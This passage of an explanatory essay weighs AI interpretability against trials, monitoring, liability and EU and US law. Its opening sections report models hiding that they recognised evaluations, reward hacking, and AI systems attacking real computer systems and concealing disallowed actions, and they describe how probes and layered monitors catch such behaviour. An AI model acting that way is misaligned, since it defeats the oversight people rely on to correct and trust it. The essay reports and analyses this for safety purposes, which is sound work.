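Anthropic used the same tool while deciding whether to release Claude Opus 4.6. The tool's descriptions indicated that in some tests the model identified the situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in its output. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model had not detected an evaluation in those tests.

Developers also inspect deployed models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents in layers. Probes first check the agent's internal activity, then a model reviews what the agent did, followed by automated investigations and then a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended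 task. The company built probes that detect this signal while the model is running. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent replication would be useful.

A probe works better as a first filter than as the basis for a final decision, because most of its alarms can be false when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million actions are harmful, and that a probe detects 95 of them but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless actions. It will raise about 10,100 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them will be correct. No company could shut down an agent at every alarm, but a second model can review the 10,100 flagged actions with far less computation than it would need to review all million.

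The same arithmetic shows that actions the probe doesn't flag can still be harmful. It misses five harmful actions, and nobody would know that number unless another method found them. These invented figures also assume that the probe works as well in use as it did when its makers tested it. As with the triage model, a probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the fault in the examples, and so may fail in a new setting.

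Internal evidence is probably most valuable after something has gone wrong, because an investigator then knows which action to explain and can test a suspected cause by experiment. Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which part of its situation influenced the decision.

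### Urgent, unreliable or unproven?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an ambitious case for this work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants the equivalent of a brain scan for models, which would reveal tendencies to deceive people or seek power before a model is released. He thought this might take five to ten years, while extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so interpretability might not be ready in time. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei would use interpretability mainly to check finished models and would largely keep it out of training, as engineers do with a test set.

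This idea is appealing because a deceptive model could produce whatever answers its testers wanted, but faking its internal activity seems much harder.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once accepted that reasoning but rejected it in 2025. He thinks its proponents hold behavioural tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. The tools for reading a network also make errors. Proving that deception is absent is even harder, because nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a network or 99.99%. Nanda expects neither behavioural tests nor interpretability to be highly reliable against a system much more intelligent than people, unless there is a major breakthrough.

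However, Nanda still wants interpretability among the safeguards, because its mistakes should differ from those of other methods. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and internal inspection misses 40%. If the two fail independently, only 4% of dangerous models get past both. But if inspection misses 90% of the dangerous models that pass the tests, 9% get past both, and inspection adds almost nothing. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. The cases of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging, because inspection detected what the output did not reveal.

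In 2025, Nanda thought that reading the chain of thought was an easier way to make early powerful systems safer. The results on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 weaken that view. They don't affect the argument about proving absence, because tools for examining a model's internals don't become more complete when its written reasoning becomes less informative.

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adjusted their plans accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues explain that the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of how networks function. It now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately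 or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey sees this as a response to growing need, since monitoring models from the outside may soon catch less. But both teams now put less effort into the complete account that someone would need to certify a model as free of dangerous mechanisms.

Barez and colleagues, who surveyed whether understanding how models work makes them safer, are cautious about even the more modest aims. They agree that behavioural training and testing can fail against a deceptive model, but they think it is unclear whether current methods for studying mechanisms are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. A developer who finds no sign of deception, using a tool that could not have detected it, may release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

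More audits with planted faults would help settle this, particularly if some teams had access to the training data but not the model's internal activity, and others the reverse. The audits would need to include different kinds of faults, because a tool that finds an objective taught through thousands of documents might not find one that arose by accident.

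## Can trials, monitoring and liability replace explanation?

A good trial can show that a black-box model helps people, and monitoring can show whether it keeps helping, so hospitals and regulators don't always need an explanation before allowing one. But trials can miss harm to small groups, and monitoring usually detects a fault only after it has hurt someone. Neither explains why a bank refused someone a loan, which the law often entitles that person to know.

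### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Critics of explanation requirements would judge models by the standard already applied to some drugs: if a trial shows that patients do better when doctors use a model, doctors should use it, even if no one can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

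Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people got more lung cancer, and died more often, than those who didn't take the supplements. The critics conclude that medical theories are often less reliable than trial results, so a doctor who prefers a less accurate model because its reasoning makes sense may put patients at risk.

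They also interpret the asthma case differently. The pneumonia models correctly predicted that patients with asthma would usually survive with the hospital care they were getting. The mistake would have been to use this prediction to decide whom to send home, which the data could not support. On this view, hospitals should use each model only for the decisions it has been validated for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases.

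This is right about the cause of the problem, but somebody has to notice that the two decisions are different. The researchers learned which patients were at risk by reading the asthma rule. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice might have revealed the same risk, but only after some patients with asthma had been sent home and died.

### Pursuing the goal directly

People usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as making sure a model doesn't discriminate. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that if we treat the black box itself as the problem, we overlook other ways of reaching that goal. In the hiring experiment, for example, swapping the names on résumés exposed a bias that the models' written reasoning didn't show.

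Krishnan also doubts that an account of a network's calculation would give people the kind of reason they want. She compares it to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary). Such an account could be accurate and still not tell us whether the answer was justified. An engineer repairing a network might need that sort of account, though. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

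Her approach works best when people can state the goal. A bank can test whether applicants' names affect its model, but it can't test for kinds of unfairness that nobody there has thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend interpretability mainly for goals that people can't fully state, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a narrower argument about health care. They describe how explanation methods can fail in decisions about individual patients and caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both internal (on data from the institutions that supplied the training data) and external (on data from elsewhere).

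Later experiments with clinicians mostly support them. In Jabbour's study, heat maps prevented little of the harm from a biased model, whereas a test on X-rays from Indiana exposed the network that had learned to recognise hospitals. But their argument concerns the methods available in 2021, and is much weaker when applied to readable models or to tools for developers who have weeks to look for faults.

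The validation recommended in place of explanation is also often missing. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a 2026 review, found that several studies with good accuracy had validated their models only on internal data or on past records from a single organisation. A hospital that forgoes explanation because it considers validation better should check that the validation has been done.

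Grote proposes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a black box in medicine is a problem if it makes it harder to ensure that the model works on new patients, or if it leads clinicians to make worse decisions with the model. A hospital with strong evidence that neither is the case would have little reason to demand an explanation as well.

### Six conditions for using a model

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, turn these objections into a proposal. They accept that studying a model's internals can provide useful evidence, but think it is a fallacy to make this the deciding condition for using the model. Society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how each surgeon's brain reaches a decision, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, malpractice suits and the power to withdraw a licence.

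They would authorise a model for a particular use rather than in general, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. In one experiment they cite, consultants with AI did better on many tasks than consultants without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct answer to one complex management problem.

Each use would need six things:

| Component | Question | Suggested evidence |
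|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose? | Share of logged queries within that purpose |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | A check for each output, and data on how accurate the checkers are |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures after release? | A statistically valid monitoring plan |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | A named party in the records |
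| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented procedure, with response times and results |
| Revocation readiness | When would someone restrict or withdraw the model? | Thresholds set in advance and a named decision-maker |

A component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆).

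Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool scores 0 on monitoring and 1 on the other five criteria. The hospital is not allowed to use it because its minimum score is 0, even though its average is 5/6, or 0.83. A tool that scores 1 on all six is eligible for authorisation, but the responsible institution can still refuse it.

The rule prevents a company from making up for a missing appeals process with excellent test results. But the yes-or-no scores hide difficult judgements. If 90% of queries fall within the authorised purpose, someone has to decide whether that scores 1 or 0, and the formula has no threshold.

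Konrad and colleagues also rated the existing rules in five areas as high, medium or low on each component:

| Area | Rated high | Rated low |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Domain, verifier, accountability | Monitoring |
| Credit | Domain, accountability, contestability | Monitoring |
| Employment | Domain | Revocation |
| Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure | Monitoring | Contestability |
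| Criminal justice | Accountability | Verifier, monitoring, contestability, revocation |

Every area has at least one low rating. The ratings are illustrative and apply to rules, not particular models. But if a low rating counted as a 0, nobody could use AI for high-stakes decisions in any of the five areas. The proposal is therefore much stricter than current practice, even though it doesn't require anyone to explain a model.

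Medicine's low rating for monitoring reflects a 2024 review of documents for 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The documents for only 62 devices (9.0%) contained a prospective post-market study, which follows a device's performance after release. Some manufacturers may do monitoring that these documents don't mention, so the share of devices monitored could be higher. Still, a hospital can't rely on monitoring in place of explanation unless someone is monitoring the device.

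Konrad and colleagues cite the 53-point gap from the triage study as evidence that understanding a model doesn't give people control over it. That figure mixes two measures, though the failed repairs in the same study do support the point. Konrad and colleagues concede, however, that inspecting a model's internals is necessary where those internals are the only reliable source of evidence, as they may be for a hidden aim to deceive people. This exception could cover many of the most serious risks from language models that recognise tests.

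### What a trial can miss

A trial measures the average result for the people who took part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers test a pneumonia model on 10,000 patients and use it for half of them:

| | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 25 of 250 (10%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| Other patients | 475 of 4,750 (10%) | 380 of 4,750 (8%) |
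| Total | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 430 of 5,000 (8.6%) |

Suppose a trial is a success because the model prevents 70 deaths overall, but the model also doubles the death rate for people with asthma. The researchers would discover this if they looked at patients with asthma separately. But if they compare hundreds of groups, some will differ by chance, and they can learn almost nothing from a group of only ten patients. Someone who had examined how the model works could tell them which groups to check. In this case, an explanation would make the trial more useful, but neither could fully replace the other.

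The comparison with drugs is also weak because an aspirin tablet contains the same substance as the tablets in the trial, while a software company may update its model several times a year. A new version may behave differently even if its test score stays the same. Even without an update, a model's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner.

Regulators can deal with some of this without asking for explanations. The FDA can authorise a manufacturer's planned changes to a model in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. However, a manufacturer can't plan for every change at the hospitals that use its model.

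### How long monitoring takes

Monitoring should catch some of these changes, but it takes time. Suppose a model misses 5% of pneumonia cases when a hospital starts using it, and a new scanner raises this to 10%. The hospital checks 100 pneumonia cases and investigates if the model missed at least ten. This check has about a 3% chance of a false alarm if the model still misses 5%, but only a 55% chance of detecting the rise to 10%.

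Checking more cases would make detection more likely, but more patients would go undiagnosed in the meantime. The hospital also has to find out which patients the model missed, perhaps by having a doctor review every X-ray. Monitoring is therefore a better safeguard against frequent, reversible mistakes, such as sending a loan application to the wrong department, than against rare and fatal ones.

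### Surgeons can answer questions

People can question a surgeon about a situation that hasn't happened yet. Before an unusual operation, a colleague can ask what she would do if the patient began to bleed heavily. She may not do what she says, and people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. But her answer can reveal a gap in her knowledge before anyone gets hurt.

A language model can answer the same question, but the experiments with hints showed that its account of its reasoning often leaves out what decided the answer. Most other models can't answer at all. Surgeons also have to explain a lot before people trust them. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that board examinations may test a surgeon's knowledge of how diseases and treatments work, and new doctors have to explain their decisions. The way surgeons are licensed is therefore a reason to ask for explanations from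 new models, at least until they have a long record.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Unlike trials and monitoring, liability can cover kinds of failure that nobody listed beforehand. A court can still award damages for them, so a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for such failures itself.

Liability is supposed to make companies careful, but an injured person normally has to prove that the model caused the harm, and often that someone was at fault. This is hard if nobody can follow the model's calculation. Glenn Rodríguez had this problem with the error on his COMPAS form. Secrecy or complexity can therefore protect a company from lawsuits. Courts could require the company to prove that its model did *not* cause the harm. The claimant would then need less of an explanation, but the company would still need to find the fault to fix it.

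### What European law requires

Two of the three provisions on explanation in the EU's AI Act set requirements for high-risk systems without requiring a readable model. Article 13 requires companies to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on it. The experiments with clinicians suggest that staying aware of this temptation will be difficult.

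*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed both articles because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, which includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives this date for medical devices.

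Systems already on the market by then come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an old, unchanged credit model without meeting Articles 13 and 14.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that these organisations, not the developers, must provide the explanation, and that the right applies even if a human was involved in the decision.

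The amendment did not postpone Article 86. Under the current timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the right before then.

The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to compare how a model treats different groups. Companies may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in more kinds of AI system. They may do this only if other data isn't enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This permission doesn't require them to look for bias.

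European data protection law already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

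The court held that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, because the customer couldn't be expected to understand it. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

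A company can find out how different data would change even a black-box model's result by rerunning the model with, say, €1,000 less debt. This is more reliable than a SHAP score, which can be the same whether a change would help or hurt the applicant. The ruling therefore requires companies to give useful and truthful reasons, but doesn't require that anyone be able to follow the whole calculation.

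### What American law requires

American lenders must send rejected applicants an adverse-action notice with specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that this applies equally to black-box models. Konrad and colleagues note that the bureau later withdrew this guidance, but the law and regulation still require the reasons. However, a notice can be quite uninformative and tell the applicant less than the Austrian customer was entitled to know. For example, it may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant has lived at the address for too short a time.

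New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a recent bias audit, a summary of the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The audit may reveal that a tool favours one group, but the rules give a rejected candidate no effective way to challenge their own result. In criminal justice, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider COMPAS scores, subject to limits and warnings.

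The FDA authorises medical devices whose calculations nobody can fully follow. Under its guidance, whether decision-support software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. If they can't, the company can still sell the software, but generally has to comply with the rules for devices. American law thus partly treats a reviewable explanation as a substitute for regulatory oversight, which Jabbour's results suggest is risky.

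### Cars and aircraft

Transport regulators rely more on performance evidence. The US road safety agency requires companies to report specified crashes involving automated driving systems, which they can do without access to the model's internals. Crash statistics can show that a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers on the same streets, but they don't give an injured pedestrian a way to challenge the company's decisions.

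The EU has separate safety rules for aircraft. The 2026 amendment requires the European Commission to take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The EU's aviation safety agency distinguished two kinds of explanation in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Engineers and accident investigators need to understand how a system behaves, while pilots need information they can use during a flight.

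### Reasons for a person, evidence for a regulator

In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt separates two sets of questions that debates about black boxes often mix. The first set covers how a system works and how it produced a particular output. The second covers how people design, test and govern it. A rejected loan applicant mainly needs to know how the system reached that decision, while a safety regulator mainly needs to know how well people tested and monitored the system.

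Suppose a bank's model makes 100,000 decisions and 99% are right. A regulator might find this acceptable, but 1,000 people have received the wrong decision. Each of them needs reasons specific enough to reveal, for example, that the bank has counted someone else's debt as theirs. But even if the bank sends everyone a clear and accurate letter explaining its decision, the regulator can't tell from the letters how often the model is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often for one ethnic group.

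Reasons given to an affected person also have to be the ones the model used. A doctor can use an explanation to check a diagnosis even if the model reached it in another way. But if a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low when the model rejected her because of her address, she may spend a year trying to earn more without improving her chances.

Regulators sometimes need to look inside a model too, and Mittelstadt notes that an effective audit may require explanations. This is most likely when a model is too new to have a track record or can detect testing. But an explanation can't replace results. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, points out that an explanation may be faithful without users understanding it, and that they may understand it without patients benefiting. Faithfulness, understanding and patient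 benefit therefore each need separate evidence.

The table compares the main safeguards on three jobs that people want explanation to do:

| Safeguard | Verifying the system | Catching errors | Limiting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial before use | Strong evidence of average results for people like the participants | Finds common errors, but may miss rare ones | Works for large groups that researchers compare separately |
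| Tests at other sites | Show whether accuracy holds there | Expose many shortcuts, but not always their cause | Work if the records include people's group |
| Monitoring | Shows whether performance lasts | Usually finds errors after they have caused harm | Can find gaps between groups if the outcome records are fair |
| Liability | Gives companies a reason to test, but is not evidence | Compensates people who can prove their case | Deters discrimination that people can prove |
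| Reasons and appeal | Little help | Good for mistakes about one person | Rarely reveals a pattern across many people |
| Reading a readable model | Shows exactly what it calculates, but not whether it works | Can find faults before anyone uses the model | Reveals unfair rules, but proxies are easy to miss |
| Post-hoc explanation of a black box | Weak, because it may be wrong or incomplete | Suggests what to test | Can point to a bias, but can't show that there is none |
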